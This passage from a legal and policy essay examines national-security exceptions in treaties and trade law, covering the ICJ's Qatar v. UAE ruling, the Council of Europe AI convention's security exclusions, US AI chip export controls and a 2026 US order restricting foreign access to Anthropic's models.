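The detainees won because the European Convention and the Covenant's equality guarantee both cover unequal treatment based on nationality. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination is narrower and covers only distinctions based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin". In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether those grounds include nationality.

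The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both broke off relations with Qatar in June 2017. The Emirates told Qatari residents to leave within 14 days and barred other Qataris from entering, though it said it never issued deportation orders. Qatar sued under the race convention, partly because the Emirates had not joined the Covenant. The race convention has no security exception or derogation clause. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the Emirates, by eight votes to seven, to let separated families reunite and students finish their courses while the case continued.

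In February 2021 the Court dismissed the case by eleven votes to six, without deciding whether the expulsions were justified. It held that "national origin" refers to a person's ties to a national or ethnic group at birth. Nationality is a legal status that a state can grant and a person can change. The convention also explicitly excludes distinctions a state makes between citizens and non-citizens.

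The UN committee that monitors the convention had taken a different view. It considers unequal treatment of non-citizens discriminatory if it is out of proportion to a legitimate aim. Qatar also pointed out that a measure against Qatari citizens falls almost entirely on people of Qatari origin. The Court replied that this was only a side effect.

The best argument for the Court's reading is that every state's immigration rules distinguish between nationalities, and the convention's drafters are very unlikely to have meant to put all visa policy in question. But under the committee's test, a government could still have defended an ordinary visa rule as proportionate. The Court's ruling means that governments do not have to defend such distinctions under the convention at all. A WTO panel examined why Saudi Arabia had tolerated the piracy of football broadcasts during the same crisis, but no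 judge ever ruled on the Emirates' reasons for telling Qataris to leave their homes.

### The AI convention and its two exclusions

Governments can also deliberately write such a gap into a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention would bind the states that ratify it, unlike the declarations on AI that governments had signed before.

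Article 10 of the AI convention requires each party to take measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. Article 17 requires governments to implement the treaty itself without discrimination on any ground. Both articles refer to existing human-rights law. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in the accompanying explanatory report that the convention creates no new human rights.

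The convention's new obligations are mostly procedural. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to select claims for fraud investigation, and the system flags people born abroad far more often than others. Existing law may already forbid this, but a claimant has little chance of proving it without knowing how the system works. The convention would require the government to assess such risks, document the system, give the people affected enough information to contest a decision, and provide somewhere for them to complain.

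None of these duties has to apply when the same system is used for national security. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Because this is a scope exclusion, a government does not have to invoke it. According to the explanatory report, the exclusion covers these activities regardless of who carries them out, which would include a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

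The convention exempts national-security activities "with the understanding that" they are consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. It is unclear how much this proviso adds. It could mean that an agency's activity falls back under the convention if it violates human rights, or it could only restate duties that governments already have. The explanatory report supports the second reading, since it traces the duty to other treaties that already cover national security.

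Article 3(4) separately excludes national defence, without any proviso. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's work. The explanatory report notes that other international law still applies to military AI.

According to the report, the convention still covers a "dual use" system to the extent that its intended uses are unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public safety, unless national security is at stake. That condition could matter a great deal in counter-terrorism, which in many countries is the job of both the police and the intelligence services.

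### Rival drafts and closed meetings

Governments considered other ways of handling security. A December 2023 draft from the Council of Europe (2023) set out three main options:

- **Option A** excluded the use of AI to protect "essential" security interests, if it was consistent with international law.
- **Option B** was self-judging, and protected any measure that a party "determines" to be necessary for its security.
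- **Option C** let a party restrict the application of particular provisions if its AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and consistent with international law.

The final clause resembles option A but is looser. It no longer requires the interest to be essential, and it covers activities "related to" protecting security as well as those that protect it. It also uses "with the understanding that" instead of "if", which makes respect for international law sound more like an assumption than a condition of the exclusion.

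Outsiders cannot say with confidence which governments wanted which version. The Council admitted 68 observers from civil society and industry but excluded them from the sessions where states drafted the text. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for closed drafting to keep countries' positions from becoming public. More is known about a parallel dispute over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom tried to limit the treaty to public bodies.

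Civil-society groups anticipated the security exclusion. In September 2023 the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs (CINGO) published *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). It argued that the treaty should either not mention national security or allow it as a ground for restricting rights only through measures that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The European Convention already treats national security this way, so the NGOs saw no reason for a blanket exemption. They also warned that the European Convention would not bind countries such as the United States and Japan, which were expected to join the AI treaty.

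The Council's own parliamentarians agreed with much of this. Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic rapporteur, called the exemption "completely unjustified" in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the legal committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. She proposed a single clause for security and defence, based on option C, that would have covered only activities "necessary" to protect them. She also complained that the drafting group had settled the treaty's scope at the last moment, leaving the full committee no time for a meaningful debate. The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights and the network of national human-rights institutions also wanted security uses of AI to be necessary and proportionate.

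Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024 without the Assembly's proposed change. Their best reply to the critics is in the explanatory report, which states that security activities interfering with human rights must still have a basis in law and, under the treaties that require it, be necessary and proportionate. Intelligence services in Europe therefore remain answerable to the European Court of Human Rights even where the AI convention does not apply. On this view, the exclusion means that governments do not have to answer twice for the same conduct or discuss secret systems at a conference of other governments.

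The wide exception was probably also part of a bargain. Negotiators wanted a treaty that the United States would sign, and it signed on the first day. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the text as a mixture of ambition and trade-offs made to reach consensus. Defenders of wide exceptions usually argue that states will not join without them, and here that argument can at least be compared with what the states did afterwards.

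### One ratification in two years

A status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a copy from October 2026, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three, and at least four more are needed.

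*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, attributes some of the delay to ordinary parliamentary procedure. But governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the treaty was in force. The conference could not impose penalties, but it would interpret the convention and might gradually develop common expectations. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", a binding text that earns governments a good reputation when they sign it, although its institutions do not yet operate. Signing has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify it.

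Excluding intelligence and defence may have helped the convention win signatures, but no state has yet ratified it. This is weak evidence against the argument that the exclusion increases participation, because a treaty without it might have attracted even fewer governments. It does show that the exclusion is not enough to make governments join quickly.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union will carry out the convention mainly through its 2024 AI Act, which has its own security exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A European Commission proposal reproduced by EU Monitor justifies excluding national security on the ground that the Union's founding treaty leaves it to each member state.

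The AI Act's "exclusively" is narrower than the convention's "related to", and the difference matters because the Act regulates products. If a company sells the same facial-recognition software to a police force and an intelligence service, the software has to meet the Act's requirements because one of its intended uses is policing. The intelligence service may then use the software without following the Act's rules for users, but the product will still have gone through the Act's checks. The convention regulates activities, so it covers the police force's use but not the intelligence service's. Neither the Act nor the convention covers a system built only for the intelligence service.

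The AI Act is also much easier to enforce, since regulators can fine companies and the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it. In 2020 that court held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. The case concerned laws requiring telephone and internet companies to hand over customer data, and the judges relied on the fact that private companies had to carry out the measures. Article 2(3) seems to be written with this reasoning in mind, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A court could still decide whether a purpose was exclusively one of national security, but if it found that it was, it would have nothing more to review under the Act.

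### What an exclusion takes away

The difference between an exclusion and an exception is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an intelligence service uses AI to choose which residents to question, and the system ranks people born in country B as more dangerous than everyone else.

Under option C, the government would have had to show that using the system was necessary. A court or an oversight body could then have asked whether the service would catch as many suspects without using birthplace. The government could also have restricted only the provisions that caused it difficulty. For example, it might have refused to tell residents how the system worked, but still had to test it for bias and keep records for a security-cleared inspector. Under the final text, it need not apply any of the convention, including the duties compatible with secrecy.

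A party may also rely on the national-security exception without telling anyone. The drafters did require notice for private companies. A party must declare whether it will apply the convention's rules to companies or deal with them by other measures, and must later report on what it has done. Norway has declared that it will apply the rules, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Ævarsdóttir notes that there is no such duty to report on security. Option C, the wording critics preferred, did not require notice either, so it would have required less of a government than the derogation rules required of Britain in 2001.

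The service is still bound by the human rights treaties, so some lawyers would say that the residents have lost nothing important. That is a fair answer if the concern is what the law says, but the law also has to be enforced. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in SecurityWeek that a text so "fraught with caveats" may be hard to enforce. A prisoner knows that the government has detained him and can look for a lawyer, but a resident whom an AI system has ranked as dangerous may never learn that the system exists. The convention's main contribution was its duties to document such systems and inform people about them.

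The European Court of Human Rights has reduced this difficulty in Europe by hearing challenges to secret surveillance from people who cannot prove they were watched. Residents of the United States and Japan cannot take their governments to that court. Both countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also limits what governments may do for security reasons, but neither has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Their residents would depend on domestic courts, and on someone telling them they had grounds to sue.

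## United States controls on AI chips and frontier models

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI models. For less than three weeks in June 2026, it also barred foreigners everywhere from using two of these models. It gave much the same reason for both measures, that a rival's armed forces or intelligence services might use the technology. The chip controls were stricter for China than for other countries, but the order on models treated Britain and Canada no better than China.

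### The October 2022 chip controls

Advanced chips run hospital software and phone apps, but they can also help engineers design missiles and nuclear weapons. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, announced rules to keep the most powerful chips out of China. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes the government as saying it feared China would use the chips to plan military operations, design weapons and monitor its citizens.

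United States export controls require a licence to sell China the most advanced chips or the equipment for making them. Americans need a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The rules also apply to many foreign companies, because a chip made abroad with American technology can need an American licence. Every high-end chip has some connection to the United States, so the government could hope to cut off nearly all of China's supply.

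According to the note, the controls were also meant to preserve the American lead in technology. Two months before the controls, President Biden had signed a law providing $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training. The United States was making only 12 per cent of the world's semiconductors, down from 37 per cent thirty years before, and none of the most advanced. A country that could lose its chip supply in a war has a good security reason to build factories at home. It is less clear that keeping another country behind in a mostly civilian technology is a security interest, and China centred its complaint on this point.

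### China's complaint at the WTO

China opened a WTO dispute (DS615) on 12 December 2022, three days after the panels ruled against the American steel tariffs. It called the chip controls "trade protectionism in nature" (Kanth 2022, *Trade*). *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) examines China's filings, which quote an American statute that makes leadership in science and manufacturing an aim of export controls. China also counted about 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements.

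The complaint relies mainly on two GATT duties. Most-favoured-nation treatment under Article I applies to exports as well as imports, so a government that makes it easy to ship a product to one country must make it equally easy for every other party. China says American officials usually refuse licences for sales to the Chinese companies on their restricted list. In January 2025 it added that updated rules presumed approval for sales to other countries. Article XI forbids most limits on exports other than taxes and charges, and specifically mentions export licences. China also brought claims under the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

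Jaffe considers it "a surprisingly close call" whether the controls breach these duties. No panel seems to have decided whether a security-based export control violates Article I, and Western governments have coordinated such controls since 1949. But that practice is weak evidence that the controls are consistent with equal treatment, because governments may have tolerated them in the belief that the security exception applied, and many of the targeted countries were outside the GATT. Article I plainly covers exports, and the American rules treat the same chip differently depending on its destination. China should therefore be able to show a breach, which would leave the United States relying on the security exception.

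The United States agreed to talks but maintained that the WTO could not review the matter. Pagán (2023) repeated this position in a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the talks. Taiwan had pointed out that its chip industry earned 26 per cent of global semiconductor revenue. The United States turned down a similar request from Russia, partly because of the invasion of Ukraine.

China has amended its complaint three times but, according to Jaffe, has not taken it to a panel. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending. Winning would be of little practical use to China, because the United States could block the ruling, as it did the steel rulings, by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

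China has gained more by retaliating. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in high-tech products. In late 2025 the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, and China eased some of its controls on critical minerals in return. A smaller country without such minerals would have little to bargain with. The deal makes it harder to argue that the suspended rule was indispensable to American security.

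### Whether a commercial chip supplies an army

If a panel ever heard the chip case, the United States would struggle to rely on an "emergency in international relations". The 2022 panels required something close to a breakdown in relations, and the United States and China still trade and hold summits. A more promising defense is the clause on military supplies, which requires no emergency and which no panel has yet interpreted.

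Ikeda (2023) proposes that a panel applying this heading consider how likely the product is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the country imposing the restriction faces military tension. According to Jaffe, Ikeda could imagine chips built to military specifications counting as "implements of war". Ordinary commercial chips are a harder case, but Jaffe cites press reports that the Chinese military has obtained some despite the ban, and concludes that the heading probably covers them too.

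That conclusion is too quick, because the heading covers ordinary goods only if the trade is "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". If a Chinese hospital buys processors to analyse X-rays, and a dealer elsewhere in the country sells the same model to an army laboratory, the dealer's sale shows that the chips are useful to the army, but the hospital is still not buying them to supply soldiers. In the drafters' example of iron ore, the exporter had to be satisfied that the ultimate purpose was military.

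The United States can reply that it cannot reliably tell a hospital from a dealer supplying the armed forces. Chinese policy encourages private companies to supply the military, and a buyer can resell a chip or rent out its computing power. This is a good argument for restricting the most powerful processors, but a weaker one for trying to hold back China's entire technology industry. That aim would be hard to fit under any of the security exception's three headings.

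### Three tiers of countries

Because chips could be resold or rented out, the United States also restricted sales to countries that were not its rivals. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers with different levels of restriction. India, Switzerland and Mexico were among the countries that could buy only a limited number of chips, according to Crouse's *Trump Rescinds Biden’s AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (2025).

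The rule would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

The tiers openly discriminated between states. Switzerland was not seen as a military threat to the United States, so the case for limiting its purchases had to be that chips or computing power might leak from there to China. One advantage of the tiers was that they were public, so the Swiss government could see which tier its country was in and lobby to change it.

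The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Resentment of unequal treatment therefore seems to have influenced the decision, even though no tribunal was involved. It is hard to say how much, because American chipmakers also wanted to sell to those countries, and critics warned that foreign competitors would take the business.

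### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved customers in China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes this as a revenue-sharing arrangement that would give the United States 25 per cent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips.

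According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an exporter must show that a chip sale to China will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

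A respectable security argument supports allowing these sales. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, argued that excluding American firms would help their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, the United States keeps some influence over them. Screening buyers may also reduce the military risk.

The 25 per cent tariff, however, does nothing to reduce that risk, because a processor that could help an army design weapons is just as dangerous after the tariff is paid. The condition about American customers protects their supply of chips, whatever the Chinese buyer intends to do. These terms make it harder to believe that security alone decides who may buy, but they would not necessarily defeat a security defence at the WTO, since the 2019 panel allowed a government to have commercial motives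 alongside a plausible security one.

Licensing data that a congressional committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved sales of 272,000 AI processors to four Chinese companies by May, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. More than half were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025 as linked to China's military. The other three, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, returned to the Pentagon's list in June after a brief appearance in February. Nvidia points out that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Even so, the United States would also have to explain to a panel why it had to keep such chips from ordinary Chinese buyers but could allow their sale to a company that its own defence department links to China's military.

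Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explanation, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage its companies to use domestic processors, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

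On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to any foreign data centre that plans to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced processors. This addresses the same problem as the 2025 tiers, but it depends partly on the buyer's intentions. A Swiss data centre with no Chinese customers would have less reason to object to this test than to a cap on all purchases in Switzerland. The administration also decided to examine exports to several countries more closely, so the buyer's location still matters.

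### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, was cautious with its Mythos models before the government intervened, because they were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, from April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to repair their own systems. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against use in hacking. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily show the government new models 30 days before release.

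On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that required the company to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreign employees at its own offices in the United States. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

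The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter did not explain why the risk had become urgent three days after Fable's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said that other public models could do the same things. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between these accounts. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

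Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that evening, although the letter had not required it to cut off Americans. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company could not block only foreigners at such short notice.

The legal basis for the letter was uncertain. It relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, using a power that the Commerce Department had apparently never used. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence users that is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq finds no precedent for using such grounds to restrict all foreigners. Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not, and Congress was considering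 a bill to give the agency the power to control such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

### Which trade promise the order touched

A country challenging the order under trade law would first have had to identify a commitment that the order broke. WTO members have never settled whether software delivered over the internet is a good or a service. If Fable is a good, the order was an export restriction that Article XI of the GATT would normally forbid. The United States could hardly have defended it under the security exception for military supplies, because a Canadian hospital checking its own software is not supplying an army. The exception for emergencies in international relations would not have fit either, because there was no emergency between the United States and Canada.

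If access to Fable is a service, it falls under the WTO agreement on services, which the Cato Institute notes has a security clause largely identical to Article XXI. The United States might never have needed that clause, because the agreement's equal-treatment duties mainly protect foreign suppliers, and the hospital is a customer. Most-favoured-nation treatment would not have helped the hospital anyway, because the order treated every foreign country alike. These commitments largely do not cover the complaint that Americans could keep a product that foreigners could not buy.

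A WTO complaint would also have been pointless because the order lasted 18 days. Under the timetable Kanth describes, a government has up to 30 days just to begin talks after another country complains.

### Trusted partners at Evian

Allied governments objected straight away. Britain asked for an exemption, and the European Union objected to discriminatory measures. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, quoted European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the affair underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty".

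The British and European responses suggest different remedies. An exemption for Britain would have made the order less damaging, but it would also have ranked foreign countries, which the original letter did not do. France or Japan could then have asked why Britain was considered safer. A general rule against discriminatory measures would have avoided the ranking, but the United States could have complied with it by excluding all foreign countries.

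At the G7 summit in Evian, France, that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warned that the United States could then grant or remove access at will, while allies competed for it. The summit did not settle who would qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that European leaders met there with Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI companies, but reached no firm conclusions.

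In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the first trusted partners, all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. A German engineer at an American power company on the list could therefore use the model, but a German power company could not. The government had evidently decided that it could manage the risk from some foreigners if it trusted their employer, though it had not yet extended this reasoning to employers in allied countries.

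OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department withdrew its order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of future models. Those commitments address the concern about misuse but give allies no assurance that the government will not cut off access again.

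### The hazard and the cost of sudden withdrawal

The government had a serious reason to worry about models like Mythos, because a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them gives spies and criminals skills that once took years to learn. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Mondaq criticizes the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record partly supports the fear that foreign military intelligence could use such models.

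Speed matters more for controls on frontier models than for most export controls, because an attacker who learns how to get around a model's safeguards can start using the model at once from anywhere, whereas a shipment of chips takes time to arrive. A government that has to consult its allies and publish its evidence before acting may act too late, and publication could spread the method. Banning only Chinese and Russian users might also achieve little, because an intelligence service can open an account through a company in Canada.

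But the same service could open an account through a company in Ohio. The order as written would have let Americans keep using a model that the government considered too dangerous for any foreigner. Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects had the same defect. If the safeguards had failed, Anthropic's decision to shut everyone out was the more logical precaution.

Some observers may also suspect the government had another motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national-security blacklist. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with the government, suggest that the concern went beyond one company. Without the government's evidence, it is hard to rule out either explanation.

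Cutting off foreign users also weakens security, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. A bank or water company in an allied country lost that help overnight. Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence about what the models can do and makes it harder to cooperate in a crisis.

Customers who can lose a product without warning will look for a substitute. The European Commission had already announced plans to rely less on American technology, and a group of British companies said it would build a "fully sovereign" model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, which a foreign government cannot switch off once they have been downloaded. RUSI notes that the most downloaded family of such models is Chinese. The United States had let Nvidia sell chips to China partly because it feared losing the market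 to Chinese competitors, and its order on models created the same risk in friendly countries.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had an obvious commercial interest in taking this position, since the order had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users. Its argument still has merit, because the government could have kept details of the flaw confidential while publishing who may apply for an exemption, how long a suspension may last and who hears an appeal.

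### What access allies have had since

Allies regained access to the public model, Fable 5, on 1 July 2026, when Anthropic made it available worldwide on the same terms inside and outside the United States. Mythos 5 remained restricted. Chatham House reported on 2 July that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to a broader group, including international partners, and presumed that the EU would regain the access it had lost.

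There is no published test for foreign governments that want to join that group. The first partners were described as American operators of critical infrastructure, which explains why they were admitted but not how a French or Japanese operator could qualify. The executive order of 2 June does not provide a test either. It offers the American government a preview of certain models before any other partner sees them, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

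The companies run access programmes, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's "trusted access" programme for cybersecurity specialists. They assess applicants by what they do, which is a better guide to risk than nationality alone. But according to RUSI, some researchers do not properly understand what kind of access they have, and each company sets its own terms. The events of June also showed that a company cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid.

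The AI Act gives EU regulators a firmer legal position, with published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them with help from independent experts. Those powers do not, however, entitle a European hospital to use a model. Since 2011, even the Nuclear Suppliers Group has told buyers of enrichment technology which conditions they must meet. By contrast, an ally seeking access to Mythos has to negotiate with Anthropic and the Commerce Department without knowing what either will require.

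## What made exceptions expand or stay narrow

The cases differ in almost everything drafters and governments can vary, so they allow a rough test of why some security exceptions grew and others stayed narrow. The table compares them on the four questions from the beginning.

| Case | Conduct covered | Who can check | Cost of invoking | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI, 1947–1997 | Nuclear materials, military supplies, war or emergency | Other governments, by consensus | Criticism, and the risk that others copy | Political embargoes continued, but governments rarely protected industries this way |
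| Russian transit ban and Saudi measures against Qatar | War or emergency | WTO panels, leniently | A WTO dispute | Russia kept its ban; Saudi Arabia and Qatar settled |
| US metal tariffs since 2018 | The health of a whole industry, which panels rejected | WTO panels, until the US appealed | Retaliation by large partners | Tariffs rose and spread to other goods |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Exports to buyers whose peaceful purpose a supplier doubts | Inspectors check buyers; nobody reviews a supplier's refusal | Lost sales | Ordinary nuclear trade continued; suppliers still restrict enrichment technology |
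| US-Argentina investment treaty | Any essential security interest, if "necessary" | Arbitrators, in full | Damages if the defence fails | Argentina invoked the clause in at least five cases |
| US-Colombia trade agreement | Any essential security interest | Arbitrators, for good faith | Legal fees | Colombia avoided paying damages |
| OECD investment commitments | National security, with no list | Other governments, by discussion | Explaining the measure | Screening spread, but governments blocked few deals |
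| Britain's human-rights derogation, 2001–2005 | An emergency threatening the life of the nation | British and European courts | Public notice and yearly renewal | Parliament replaced detention of foreigners with milder controls on any suspect |
| Council of Europe AI convention | All AI activities related to national security | Nobody under the convention | Nothing | None yet, as the treaty is not in force |
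| US controls on AI chips | Sales that might help China's armed forces | A WTO panel, if China asks for one | Chinese bans on mineral exports | The US suspended one rule and licensed some sales |
| US order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Use by any foreigner | No international body in practice | Protests from allies | The US withdrew the order after 18 days |

Eleven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they underrepresent undisputed measures, which rarely leave a record. One counterexample therefore does not refute an explanation, though it does show that another factor also affected the outcome.

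### Wording and outside review

The wording of a security exception seems to affect how much it protects a government. India defended the cancellation of a satellite contract under two treaties. It escaped part of its liability under its treaty with Mauritius, which was more loosely worded, but none under its treaty with Germany.

But the wording of Article XXI, unchanged since 1947, cannot explain why governments began to use it differently. In 2001 the US Commerce Department investigated imports of iron ore and semi-finished steel under Section 232 and found no threat to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). In 2018 it found that steel imports were a threat, and the United States then imposed tariffs. Both the steel market and the administration had changed in between.

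The British detention case is the best evidence that outside review keeps exceptions narrow, because Parliament gave up a power that the House of Lords had condemned. The metal tariffs are evidence against this, because the United States raised and extended them after losing before every panel that reviewed them. Review also isn't necessary for restraint. In the GATT's first fifty years, governments rarely cited security to protect an industry, although no tribunal could have stopped them.

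Yearly renewal probably helped keep the exception narrow in Britain too, because ministers would have had to ask Parliament to renew the detention power just after losing in court. The American tariffs, by contrast, never needed a vote in Congress. Expiry dates may therefore explain some of the restraint that is usually credited to courts.

### What an exception should cost

Many trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a government suspend a commitment without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask how large the penalty for using one should be. They model two identical countries that have promised each other low trade barriers. In each period, domestic firms press their governments for protection, and the strength of that pressure changes unpredictably. A government may raise its barriers for that period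 if it accepts a penalty, k. It then returns to the agreement with its reputation intact.

Each government compares k with B, its gain from breaking the promise in that period. It keeps the promise if B is smaller than k and uses the clause if B is larger. When k is close to zero, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little.

A very high penalty is also dangerous. Above some threshold K, the penalty outweighs the benefit of staying in good standing, so a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement instead of accepting the penalty. Severe pressure eventually comes, and the agreement then collapses. The two countries therefore do best to agree in advance on the penalty that makes the agreement most valuable to them, or on K if that penalty would be higher than K.

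Rosendorff and Milner also conclude that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can later suspend. This is a more precise version of the argument that states will not sign without an exception. However, it supports only exceptions that carry a moderate penalty for use, not those that states can invoke without penalty.

The evidence comes mainly from ordinary trade protection. Under the old GATT, a government that used Article XIX, the escape clause for surges in imports, had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used antidumping duties, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the 1990s, negotiators tried to make the escape clause more attractive by suspending exporters' right to retaliate for the first three years. Article XIX also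 required the strictest proof that imports had caused injury, so compensation was not its only difference from antidumping.

The theory does not explain Article XXI well. Rosendorff and Milner list the national-security exception among the GATT's safeguards, yet it requires no compensation and no proof of injury. Under the theory, governments should have used it constantly. Pelc (2016), in *The Twin GATT Exceptions*, asks why an exception that governments could apparently use without penalty, and that had no effective check, had not brought down the trading system. Pelc (2016), in *The Great Recession and Beyond*, concludes that loose exceptions have historically fallen into disuse rather than been abused, and writes that "governments seek paperwork."

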